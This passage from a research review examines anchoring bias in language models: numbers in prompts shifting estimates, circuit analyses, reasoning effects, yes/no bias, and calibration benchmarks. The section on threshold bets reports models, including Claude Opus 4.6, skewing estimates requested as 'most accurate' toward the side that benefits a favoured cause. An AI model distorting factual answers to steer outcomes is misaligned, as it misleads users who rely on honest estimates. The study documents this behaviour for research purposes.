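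In a check with shorter lists of options, the instruction-tuned Qwen's answers moved away from the number in the prompt when there were only two options. A high number lowered its average answer by 42% of the range, which simple copying cannot explain. The low and high numbers both moved the average in the expected direction for only 2% of items with two options, compared with 66% with nine. Results from long lists may therefore be a poor guide to yes/no questions, which also offer only two answers.

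To find which parts of each model were involved, Owusu and colleagues treated it as a network of parts joined by connections. They estimated how much each part or connection affected the model's preference between the correct option and the matching one. They then kept the activity of the most important ones from the control prompt, replaced all other activity with that from the prompt containing the number, and measured how much of the difference between the prompts they recovered. Averaged over selections of different sizes, the best method based on connections recovered 92% to 97% of the difference, compared with 60% to 71% for the corresponding method based on individual parts. The effect seems to depend more on the connections between parts than on a few biased parts.

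In Llama these routes were concentrated in earlier layers, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result for the same model. In Qwen they were concentrated in the middle and later layers, so anchoring is not an early-layer effect in every model.

Low and high numbers affected the answer through much the same connections. About two thirds of the most important 5% of connections were the same for both, and connections selected using one number worked almost as well for the other. This overlap would occur whether the model favours whichever option matches the number or treats the number as evidence. Which connections mattered depended more on instruction tuning than on whether the number was low or high. In the base Qwen with low numbers, the model's own top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the difference, but the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. Anyone who tried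 to remove anchoring by disabling particular connections would have to check the result again after further training.

### A random number or a reliable source

Changing only the number's stated source tests the hint explanation more directly. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new ones. Each number was the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. One prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. Another attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. If a model treats numbers as hints, its estimate should move further toward the number when the prompt attributes it to the reliable source.

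Jhang calculated the anchoring index from the logarithms of the estimates and numbers. When the prompt described the numbers as random, the index for Qwen3-8B was about 0.95. The high number was 2.25 times the low one, and the model's typical estimates differed by a factor of about 2.15. The model adopted the random numbers almost completely, which can be explained by copying but not by sensible use of a hint.

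The same index was only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, and also small for GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Part of this improvement may come from better recall of the facts in the questions, so the results do not show that the newer models ignore random numbers. A model that can recall the correct answer is unlikely to move toward a false number, even when the prompt calls the number's source reliable. Huang and colleagues selected the questions in 2025 to be unfamiliar to common models, but in a preliminary test GPT-6.1 gave the true value too often for Jhang to run the planned significance tests on its answers.

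### When an outcome depends on the threshold

A number can also influence a model's estimate because the model has a reason to prefer an answer above or below it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for quantities that are hard to know, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said that the user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Another version swapped the causes. Both versions asked for the most accurate estimate.

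Betley and colleagues set the threshold at the median of each model's own unprompted estimates, so the estimates of a model that ignored the bet would fall on the good side half the time. They collected 900 answers per model for each version of the bet, across nine questions. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the good side about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

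Anchoring does not explain these results. If the threshold alone raised the share of estimates above it, the share on the good side would rise in one version and fall in the other. Betley and colleagues averaged the two versions to cancel this effect.

The results were similar with thresholds at the 20th and 80th percentiles of the unprompted estimates. A model that ignores the bet would still land on the good side 50% of the time on average. At the 80th percentile, for example, it would do so 20% of the time when high estimates are good and 80% of the time when low estimates are good. The bias is therefore not limited to thresholds in the middle of a model's range, where a small change in the estimate is enough to reach the other side.

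It is hard to tell from these estimates whether the threshold also acted as an anchor. Suppose the bet determines 80% of a model's answers and the threshold has no other effect. With T at the 80th percentile, the share of estimates above it would average 44% over the two versions, compared with 20% without a bet. The average alone would look like a large shift toward the threshold.

The models' reasoning also differs from what a pull toward the threshold would produce. In one example, the threshold was 40 million and low estimates were good. Claude Opus 4.6 revised its estimate from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, stopping only after it had crossed the threshold. Under the fixed-point model, the estimate would have approached 40 million but stayed above it.

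### Does longer reasoning reduce anchoring?

Reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer, which people often compare to careful thought. If anchoring comes from a hasty first reaction, reasoning should reduce it. Huang and colleagues concluded that reasoning helps somewhat, because the two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates of anchoring among the eleven models they tested.

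DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which generate a separate reasoning text, showed anchoring on 19 and 20 of the 60 two-question items, respectively. GPT-4o, which does not generate one, showed it on 22. The models also differ in training, size and knowledge, so reasoning may not explain this small difference.

Huang and colleagues also tested prompts on two models without built-in reasoning. Asking the models to think carefully did not reduce the number of anchored items. Asking them to set a standard for their judgment before answering reduced anchoring on the two-question items from 38% to 19% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 43% to 35% in Qwen2.5-7B. But the same prompt increased anchoring on slot-machine numbers from 29% to 33% of items in Llama and from 35% to 50% in Qwen. This suggests that the prompt did not help the models disregard irrelevant numbers in general, which should have reduced both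 effects.

Some support comes from a different setting. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations in which the seller tried to anchor the buyer. Reasoning models were less affected, according to Jhang's summary. However, a buyer can learn something about what the seller wants from an opening price, so ignoring it completely would be a mistake.

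Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, measured the length of the reasoning instead of relying on a model's label. The experiment tested six biases in seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families, with reasoning limited to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. In the five management scenarios that tested anchoring, models chose an option on a numbered scale, with and without an anchor in the scenario.

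The anchor moved the average choice toward itself by 16% of the scale (95% confidence interval 11% to 21%), or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. The effect appeared in all seven models, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it. When Kraishan combined all six biases, reasoning models were no less biased than related models without reasoning.

The limits were a poor measure of how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437 tokens under the lowest positive limit and 620 under the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 under all three. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model often exceeded the 1,024-token limit, and their reasoning could not be switched off. Kraishan therefore compared the effect with the number of tokens each model actually used.

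Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 allow the cleanest comparison because each answered both with and without reasoning. There was no sign in either model that a few hundred tokens of reasoning reduced anchoring. The experiment used only five anchoring scenarios, so it could have missed a moderate reduction, and it did not test reasoning of many thousands of tokens.

When Kraishan asked the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by about 9% of its original size, and the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Restating puts the number in the model's own text just before the answer, so anchoring should have increased if copying the most recent number were the main cause.

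Comparing short and long answers from the same model can also be misleading. Betley and colleagues found that longer reasoning usually went with less bias in their donation bets. But models tended to reason for longer when their first estimate was on the bad side of the threshold than when it was on the good side. The long answers therefore included more cases that started on the bad side, which could make reasoning seem to reduce bias even if it didn't.

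The two sides of this disagreement used different tasks. Most SynAnchors questions have a factual answer, which reasoning can help a model recall or calculate. Owusu and Feldman's result suggests that if reasoning makes the model more confident, the number should influence it less, even if its answer is wrong. Kraishan's scenarios require a judgment that the model can't settle by recalling a fact. So reasoning may reduce anchoring by making the model surer of its estimate, without making it any better at disregarding the number.

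A good test would vary only the reasoning, on many questions that the model cannot answer from memory. Jhang's experiment came close, because it included one Gemini model at a low and a high reasoning setting. But at both settings the model could answer too many of the questions from memory for the planned tests of anchoring.

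## Language models' yes/no answers at different thresholds

Jacowitz and Kahneman's check would also work on a single language model by comparing its yes/no answers with its unprompted estimates from separate conversations. A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that makes this full comparison, only studies that cover parts of it.

### Comparisons that contradict a model's own estimates

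In the closest study, *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) had ten open models compare two things with each other rather than one thing with a number. They asked questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and separately asked for each river's length. They did the same for nine other quantities, including city populations and building heights.

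The models would have been right much more often if they had followed their own estimates. The smallest models chose the correct item barely more often than chance. The order of the two items had an especially strong effect. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. For the smallest models, a formula based only on order, fame and word associations predicted their choices better than their own estimates did.

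Some contradictions would occur even if a model always compared its own estimates, because its estimates vary from run to run. Lehmann and colleagues also kept only the most confident of three estimates for each item, and that estimate may be more accurate than the one the model uses when comparing. But neither point explains why the order of the items mattered.

The largest models' answers agreed with their own estimates more often when those estimates were far apart, while distance made almost no difference for the smallest models. If threshold questions work the same way, large models should make most of their errors when the threshold is near their own estimate, as in the gating model, and small models should make errors at any distance, as if guessing. The study cannot test this, because its questions contain no threshold.

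Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and their agreement with their own estimates by about as much, but many contradictions remained. In some of the reasoning texts, the model settled on an answer before producing numbers to support it.

### Does the probability fall as the threshold rises?

Any river longer than 600 km is also longer than 500 km, so the probability of exceeding a threshold should never rise as the threshold rises. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this on three models with ten series of forecasting questions, each series using six thresholds. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

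Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models gave an event and its negation probabilities that added up to 1, and whether they gave two descriptions of the same event the same probability. When models answered each question in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and test. When a model answered all the questions about a scenario in one conversation, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

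The high failure rate in separate chats could occur without a large bias. A series failed if any two of its six probabilities were in the wrong order, however small the difference, and a model's stated probability varies from run to run. Suppose the probability should fall by 3 percentage points at each step and every answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. About a third of neighbouring pairs would then be in the wrong order, and most series would fail.

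*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of such violations in forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the news. Combining ten independent runs reduced their size by 53%. Averaging ten runs removes about 68% of random error, so violations caused by random error alone should shrink by at least that much. Some of the violations therefore probably recur whenever the model gets the same questions.

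By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent results for most models on a similar check, one of the ten kinds in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compared probabilities for different outcomes of the same event, which should be easier to keep in order if the model sees the outcomes together.

A model can pass this test and still be biased by the threshold. The share of "yes" answers still falls as T rises if the model shifts its best guess partway toward the threshold, sometimes guesses, or tends to say yes. A consistent rise would need another explanation, because a partial pull never moves the best guess by more than the threshold moves. The model might treat a higher threshold as evidence that the quantity is higher still. For instance, it might take "at least 75%" as a sign that Russia already controls nearly all of Donbass.

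### Do models lean toward "yes"?

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, found no general tendency to say "yes" in 16 open models. They used two sets of questions, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?", in which half of the correct answers were "yes". They measured bias as the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions. Without examples in the prompt, all four model families leaned toward "yes" on one set, but three leaned toward "no" on the other. Adding two examples to the prompt also reversed the direction of the bias for some families.

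Bhatt and Ivanova then tried two corrections. In one, they subtracted the preference for "yes" or "no" that the model showed when the prompt contained no question, but this often overcorrected. In the other, they measured the average log probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 80% of the questions, then shifted the probabilities for the remaining 20% so that the averages would match. This removed almost all of the bias and raised average accuracy slightly.

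The second correction would be harmful if all the thresholds were high. It assumes that half of the answers should be "yes", but if every threshold is at the 85th percentile of the model's estimates, only 15% should be. Forcing the averages to match would push that share toward 50%, creating the same surplus of "yes" answers that a shift produces. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the correction from questions asked in both directions. Unless the quantity equals T, exactly one of "more than T" and "less than T" is true, so half of the answers should be "yes" wherever the thresholds are.

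Asking a question in both directions also measures yes-saying in models, as it does in people. If a model says "yes" regardless of the question with a constant probability a, its two shares of "yes" answers add up to 1 + a. A sum below 1 indicates a tendency to say "no". *Beyond Calibration* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to the probabilities models give for a claim and its negation. The average sum was 1.054 for Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, and 0.736 for a Qwen model.

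When the second question named the other possible answers instead of negating the claim, the sums were 1.004 for Jev and 0.673 for Qwen. Jev's small surplus therefore seems to come from how it handles negation. Qwen leaned toward "no" in both versions.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concluded that five models lean toward "no" in English even when "no" expresses agreement, but the published counts suggest a different conclusion. Braun asked 3,394 questions about legal texts in three forms: a choice between two labels (such as "valid" and "void"), "Do you agree that this is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this is valid?" The percentages below come from the published counts.

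| Model | First label chosen (%) | "Yes" to "agree?" (%) | "Yes" to "disagree?" (%) | Sum of "yes" shares (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 67 | 59 | 126 |
| Mistral-24B | 80 | 42 | 78 | 120 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88 | 75 | 53 | 128 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | 38 | 92 | 130 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 42 | 57 | 98 |

The last column would be 100 for a model with no preference for either word, so four of the five models said "yes" too often. A "no" to the "disagree" question corresponds to the first label, but Braun compared these answers with choices of the second label. In all five models, the "no" answers were less common than choices of the first label.

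Some models may have read "disagree" as "agree". This could help explain the surplus in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, but not in Mistral or Llama-3.3-70B. Those two answered "yes" to fewer than half of the "agree" questions, so reading both questions the same way would have made their sums less than 100. The choice between labels is also an imperfect baseline, because the labels always appeared in the same order and the models may have favoured the first one.

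### Slope and crossing point

A model that says "yes" too rarely may have trouble telling the cases apart, or it may need unusually strong evidence before it says "yes". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separated these possibilities in 44 open models. They asked whether using a tool would be wise, for example a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule gave each question an evidence score x from −3 to 3, according to how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal. They then fitted the curve

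P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x − τ)))

The slope s measures how sharply "yes" answers increase with the evidence. The crossing point τ is the score at which half of the model's answers are "yes", and it should be close to zero.

Slopes generally increased with model size within a family, but size did not determine the crossing point. Two versions of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models with a well-determined crossing point, 18 answered "yes" less often than they should have under the rule.

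Dong and colleagues also reversed the questions, asking, for instance, whether using the tool would be a mistake. If a model is biased toward answering "no", the bias raises the crossing point under the original wording and lowers it by the same amount under the reversed wording. Half the difference between the two crossing points measures this bias, and their average measures how much evidence the model needs. In four of the 16 models tested this way, the bias explained most of the apparent caution. The other 12 were still cautious after the correction.

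These questions are about actions, so the results do not show how models treat a threshold such as 500 km. However, they point to a problem with fitting a simple curve. The share of "yes" answers jumped between scores of −1 and 0 and was nearly flat on either side. In 9 of the 21 models it never reached 50%, so the 50% crossing points for those models come only from the fitted curve. A fit for threshold questions should therefore allow the curve to level off before 0% or 100%, as it would if the model sometimes guessed.

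### Thresholds that tell a model when to answer

A number in a prompt can also set a rule for when a model should answer. Suppose a prompt asks for a person's year of birth and tells the model to answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%. The 75% is a threshold for answering, whereas the 500 in a question about a river's length is a possible answer. The model has to estimate its own chance of being right and compare that with 75%. Raising the threshold to 90% should make it answer less often, and a model that does not adjust to the change has failed to follow an instruction, even if all its estimates are unbiased.

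*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether 12 versions of four small open models abstain when their confidence is below a stated threshold. With a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it. Moon notes that the stated threshold could have changed the models' confidence. If a 90% threshold pulled their confidence toward 90%, that would be a form of anchoring, but the experiment cannot distinguish this from a failure to follow the rule.

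In another test, Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only about 3 points. A model that can compare two stated numbers may still not compare a stated number with its own belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models' actions vary systematically with their beliefs but do not always follow from their stated probabilities and the rule in the prompt.

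### How to run the full test

The test needs quantities that the model can't recall, because recalled answers don't vary enough to give useful percentiles. The researcher first collects unprompted estimates in separate conversations, using the same settings as for the later yes/no questions. With 400 estimates and 400 yes/no answers, the difference between two shares near 15% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a pull weight of 0.4, which would add 11.5 points at one standard deviation above the mean. A pull weight of 0.1 would add only 2.5 points, so detecting it requires more answers or many questions.

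With an open model, the researcher can calculate the share above T from the probabilities of the digits. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, developed this calculation to train models on measurements known only to lie above or below some limit. If the digits of T are t₁, t₂ and so on, then

P(Y > T) = Σⱼ P(t₁ … tⱼ₋₁) × P(next digit > tⱼ | t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

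For three-digit answers and a threshold of 500, an answer is above T if it starts with 6 or more, if it starts with 5 and continues with a digit above 0, or if it starts with 50 and ends in a digit above 0. Suppose the model gives a 7% probability to a first digit of 6 or more and 10% to a 5. After a 5, it gives 85% to a digit above 0, and after 50 it gives 40% to a digit above 0. The share above T is

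0.07 + 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.161

The digits of T serve only as the start of a possible answer, so the prompt still contains no threshold. The method requires answers of a fixed length, so 42 is written as 042. It also leaves out any reasoning unless the researcher generates that first. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) instead trains a separate predictor to recover the percentiles of a model's answers, though the training requires sampled answers.

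Next, the researcher sets thresholds at the 5th, 15th, 30th, 50th, 70th, 85th and 95th percentiles of the unprompted estimates, and one far above them all. Models often give round numbers, so many estimates may equal a threshold of exactly 500 and be neither above nor below it. Choosing a nearby value that few estimates match avoids this.

Each threshold needs both wordings, "more than T?" and "less than T?", and both answer orders, "Answer yes or no" and "Answer no or yes". This makes 32 prompts per quantity. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses a similar design, asking for either the larger or the smaller quantity and placing the quantities before or after the comparison. Every prompt should start a new conversation, because Filbry and colleagues found that models give more consistent answers when they can see their earlier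 ones.

The last step is to fit a curve for each quantity and wording. Let z be the threshold's position among the unprompted estimates, converted to a normal scale, so that z is 0 at the median and about 1.64 at the 95th percentile. The curve is

P(above T) = g/2 + (1 − g)Φ(b(c − z))

where b is the slope, c the crossing point and g the guess rate. If the question has no effect, b is 1 and both c and g are 0.

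| Explanation | Crossing point | Slope | Threshold far above the estimates | "More" and "less" wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, or fixed-point pull | At the median | 1 | Almost no answers above T | Agree |
| Shift, or comparison error | At the median | Below 1 | Few answers above T | Agree |
| Guessing | At the median | About 1 after fitting g | Levels off at g/2 | Agree |
| Constant yes-saying | Higher for "more", lower for "less" | Close to 1 | Too many answers above T for "more" only | Differ |
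| Two unconnected ways of answering | Different for each quantity | Any | Varies | Agree for each quantity |

A shift with a pull weight of 0.4 gives a slope of 0.6 and raises the share above the 95th percentile from 5% to 16%. Answering "yes" regardless of the threshold with a probability of 0.13 moves the crossing point to about the 57th percentile for "more" questions and the 43rd for "less" questions. If the answers also depend on whether "yes" or "no" comes first in the instruction, the researcher can average the answers from the two orders before fitting the curve.

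The last row of the table describes a model whose yes/no answers do not come from its estimates. Its unprompted estimates of a river's length might have a median of 400 km, while its yes/no answers switch between mostly "yes" and mostly "no" at 650 km under both wordings. A pull toward the threshold would leave the crossing point at 400 km. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) gives an example of how much the question format can matter. Jev gave a passage a probability of 0.93 when choosing from ten that might support an answer, but 0.31 when asked "yes" or "no" about that passage alone.

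Combining different quantities before fitting the curve could make this disconnection look like anchoring. If the crossing points vary around the median with a standard deviation of 1.33 on the z scale, the combined curve crosses at the median with a slope of 0.6, just as it would after a shift with a pull weight of 0.4. Fitting a separate curve to each quantity would distinguish the disconnection from anchoring, because under the disconnection each curve would cross at its own point and could still have a slope of 1.

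## Calibration benchmarks built from threshold questions

A calibration benchmark compares the probabilities that forecasters give with what later happens. If the outcome is a number, such as a temperature or a company's earnings, question writers first have to turn it into an event, usually by setting a threshold. For example, one August 2026 question in *Futurex Online*, a set of forecasting questions for AI agents, is whether Analog Devices will report quarterly earnings of at least $3.00 a share.

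Benchmarks built from threshold questions mostly ask for a probability, so the relevant question is whether the threshold changes that probability. None of the benchmarks below measures this directly. But the shift model predicts how a pull toward the threshold would affect a forecaster's score, and published results on language models suggest that the pull could easily go unnoticed.

### From a number to an event

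*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that generates many of its questions automatically. At its launch, about two thirds of the question bank came from databases of records such as temperatures, share prices and armed conflicts. The rest came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people write the questions.

Software generates the database questions by filling in templates. In one template, forecasters estimate the probability that the daily average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, will be higher on a later date than on the day forecasts are due, so T is the temperature on the due date. They give a separate probability for each of eight later dates, from a week to ten years away. Other templates set T above the current value. For example, forecasters estimate the probability that a chess player's rating will be at least 1% higher.

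The number shown with the question is not always T. In the Abbeville example, forecasts were due on 21 July 2024, but the question gave the temperature for 12 July, 17.95°C, because the organisers had prepared it that day. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, points out that these old values can be quite different from the correct ones, so Murphy's forecasting system looks up the current figure where it can. A forecaster who relies on the old value compares the future temperature with the wrong number, which can act as an anchor even though it is not the threshold.

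For questions from prediction markets, the last recorded value is the market price or the average forecast of the platform's users, so it is already a probability.

### How the threshold sets the base rate

Murphy calculated how often each type of ForecastBench database question resolved to "yes". For conflict data, the rate was 23% for questions about any increase and 0% for questions about a tenfold increase. It was 1% for questions on whether a chess rating would rise by at least 1%, and 58% for questions on whether a share price would rise at all.

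The threshold also determines how hard a question is. Probability forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. Someone who knows only that a type of event happens with frequency p, and always gives that probability, scores p(1 − p) on average. This is 0.244 for the share prices but only 0.010 for the chess ratings. A low average score may therefore mean only that the thresholds made the questions easy.

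ForecastBench adjusts its scores for question difficulty. Since March 2026 its main measure has been the Brier Index, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

On database questions, Murphy's system scored 62.4, the best of the five AI systems compared. Submitting the base rate for each type of question, without using a language model, scored 58.3. Recognising the template and knowing its base rate was therefore enough to gain about two thirds of the best system's advantage over a constant 50% forecast.

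### What a pull toward the threshold costs

Suppose again that a forecaster's best guess is 400 with a standard deviation of 100, and that this accurately describes their uncertainty. In the shift model, a pull weight of 0.4 raises the probability they give for "more than 500" from the correct 15.9% to 27.4%.

When an event has a true probability p and a forecaster gives f, the expected Brier score is

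p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term, 0.134 in the example, is unavoidable. The second, 0.013, comes from the error, so the pull makes the expected score about 10% worse. If every item were like this one, the Brier Index would fall from 63.5 to 61.7, a drop a little smaller than the 2.3-point gap between Murphy's system and GPT-5 on database questions.

The cost depends on how far T is from the forecaster's best guess. The table uses the same pull weight throughout.

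| Distance of T from best guess | Event happens (%) | Forecast after the pull (%) | Best possible Brier score | Cost of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 SD | 30.9 | 38.2 | 0.213 | 0.005 |
| 1 SD | 15.9 | 27.4 | 0.134 | 0.013 |
| 1.5 SD | 6.7 | 18.4 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| 2 SD | 2.3 | 11.5 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| 3 SD | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The first row describes ForecastBench's share-price questions fairly well. Today's price is close to the middle of the range of likely future prices, so the forecast should be close to 50% with or without a pull toward the threshold, and whether the forecaster expects small or large price movements. These questions therefore provide almost no evidence about anchoring or overconfidence. Murphy found that all the systems performed at chance level on them.

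Temperatures are different because they change with the seasons. One of the dates in the Abbeville question was in January, when the temperature was almost certain to be lower than in July, so even a strong pull toward T would have raised the probability only slightly. An October date leaves more room for error, because a July temperature is then unlikely but not impossible. Murphy found that the language model did poorly on seasonal data and replaced the model with a simple statistical estimate for these questions. A pull toward the current temperature could cause this, but so could difficulty reading a long list of figures, and Murphy did not test which was responsible.

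Detecting the loss of accuracy from a pull toward the threshold takes a lot of data. If researchers had forecasts made with and without the pull for the same items, and every threshold was one standard deviation from the best guess, they would need about 160 resolved items before the average difference in Brier score was twice its standard error. They would need more if many thresholds were near the median.

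### Two errors that cancel out

A calibration curve plots how often events happen against the probability that forecasters gave them, and it is a diagonal line for a well-calibrated forecaster. The forecaster in the example is well calibrated without the pull. With the pull, events they call 27% likely happen 16% of the time, and at a threshold of 300, events they call 73% likely happen 84% of the time. Their probabilities are too close to 50%, so they look underconfident.

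Now suppose another forecaster also gives a best guess of 400 and a standard deviation of 100, but the real errors have a standard deviation of 167. This forecaster is overconfident. Without a pull, they give a 15.9% chance that the quantity will exceed 500, although it does so 27.4% of the time. With a pull weight of 0.4, they give the correct 27.4%.

| Forecaster | Probability given for "more than 500" (%) | Event happens (%) | Expected Brier score | 90% intervals that contain the truth (%) |
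|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated, no pull | 15.9 | 15.9 | 0.134 | 90 |
| Well calibrated, with pull | 27.4 | 15.9 | 0.147 | 90 |
| Overconfident, no pull | 15.9 | 27.4 | 0.212 | 68 |
| Overconfident, with pull | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0.199 | 68 |

The last column assumes that the forecaster gives a range for the quantity without seeing a threshold. The overconfident forecaster gives 236 to 564 as a 90% interval, but the truth falls inside it only 68% of the time. The Brier scores in the last two rows are higher because this forecaster's guesses are less accurate, so those scores are comparable only with each other.

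In the shift model, the two errors cancel at every threshold, not just at 500. A pull weight of 0.4 always makes a standard deviation of 100 look like 167, so the whole calibration curve lies on the diagonal. A benchmark of only threshold questions would therefore rate this forecaster as perfectly calibrated, even though the forecaster's intervals would miss the outcome about a third of the time instead of a tenth.

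Removing the pull toward the threshold would make this forecaster's scores worse. A developer who trained a model to ignore thresholds might see its calibration worsen and conclude that the training had failed, when it had only exposed the model's overconfidence.

### How often models' intervals contain the truth

Language models are overconfident in their numerical estimates. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from the news, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The models could search an archive of older articles. No model's intervals contained the true value 90% of the time. For most models, the rate was above 80% for quantities between 1 and 10 but below 65% for quantities above 100,000.

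*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger shortfalls. The 95% intervals that 11 models gave for statistics on health, personality and jobs contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tests smaller and older models on questions that require only the right power of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania.

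The table's last column shows the pull weight that would hide each model's overconfidence on threshold questions if its errors were normally distributed around its best guess. These weights are calculated from the coverage figures and do not come from the papers.

| Source and model | Stated confidence (%) | Intervals that contain the truth (%) | Pull weight that would hide the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
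| Qin and Andriushchenko, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 | 79.1 | 0.24 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, GPT-5.4 | 90 | 75.3 | 0.30 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, DeepSeek v3.2 | 90 | 61.5 | 0.47 |
| Epstein and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 90 | 63 | 0.45 |
| Hobor and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 95 | 42.6 | 0.71 |
| Hobor and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 95 | 20.0 | 0.87 |

The weights in the first four rows are similar to the anchoring indexes that Huang and colleagues measured, which averaged between 0.28 and 0.61 in the models listed earlier. But those indexes measure how far a threshold pulls the estimate a model gives afterward, and nobody has shown that thresholds pull the same models' probabilities as strongly. For the models in the last two rows, a pull of that size would hide only part of the overconfidence.

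Some of the failures that Hobor and colleagues found come more from bad guesses than from narrow intervals. On questions from a US health survey, the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues describe this as an anchoring bias toward low values, but the prompts contained no number that could have served as an anchor. Adding a threshold of 40% to the prompts might have improved these estimates.

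Overconfidence also depends on how researchers measure it. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for 90% intervals, 63% of them contained the truth, and asking for 99% intervals raised this to only 64%. Intervals that they built from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer contained the truth much more often, 85% of the time at the 90% level and 90% at the 99% level.

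Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares performance on yes/no and numerical questions in its tournaments for AI systems. In spring 2026, a team of ten AI systems scored 2.51 points below a team of professional forecasters on 63 yes/no questions, but 3.47 points above it on 21 numerical questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed by more on numerical questions than on yes/no questions. Metaculus warns that the samples are small, but the results give no reason to assume that a ranking based on one format will hold for the other.

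### When the threshold is evidence

The penalty of 0.013 assumes that T carries no information about the outcome. If T is instead the independent best guess of an equally reliable forecaster, the first forecaster should move their estimate halfway to T and reduce their standard deviation to 71. The right probability for "more than 500" is then 24.0%.

| Probability given | Cost if T is an informed guess | Cost if T is random |
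|---|---|---|
| 15.9% (ignores T) | 0.007 | 0 |
| 24.0% (treats T as an informed guess) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 27.4% (shift with a pull weight of 0.4) | 0.001 | 0.013 |

The forecaster who gives 27.4% moves too far in both cases, but still scores better than one who ignores T when the thresholds are informed guesses, and worse when they are random. A benchmark with only one kind of threshold cannot distinguish a forecaster who judges how informative T is from one who always moves toward it.

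ForecastBench's thresholds are a special case because a threshold such as today's share price is very informative. But a forecaster who has looked up the price has already used that information, so moving an estimate closer to the price because the question mentions it would count the same evidence twice.

A preference for the status quo can add to or offset a pull toward the threshold T. The standard Metaculus prompt includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. If T is well above the current value, following this advice lowers the estimated probability of exceeding T, whereas a pull toward T raises it. If T is the current value, both move the best guess toward T.

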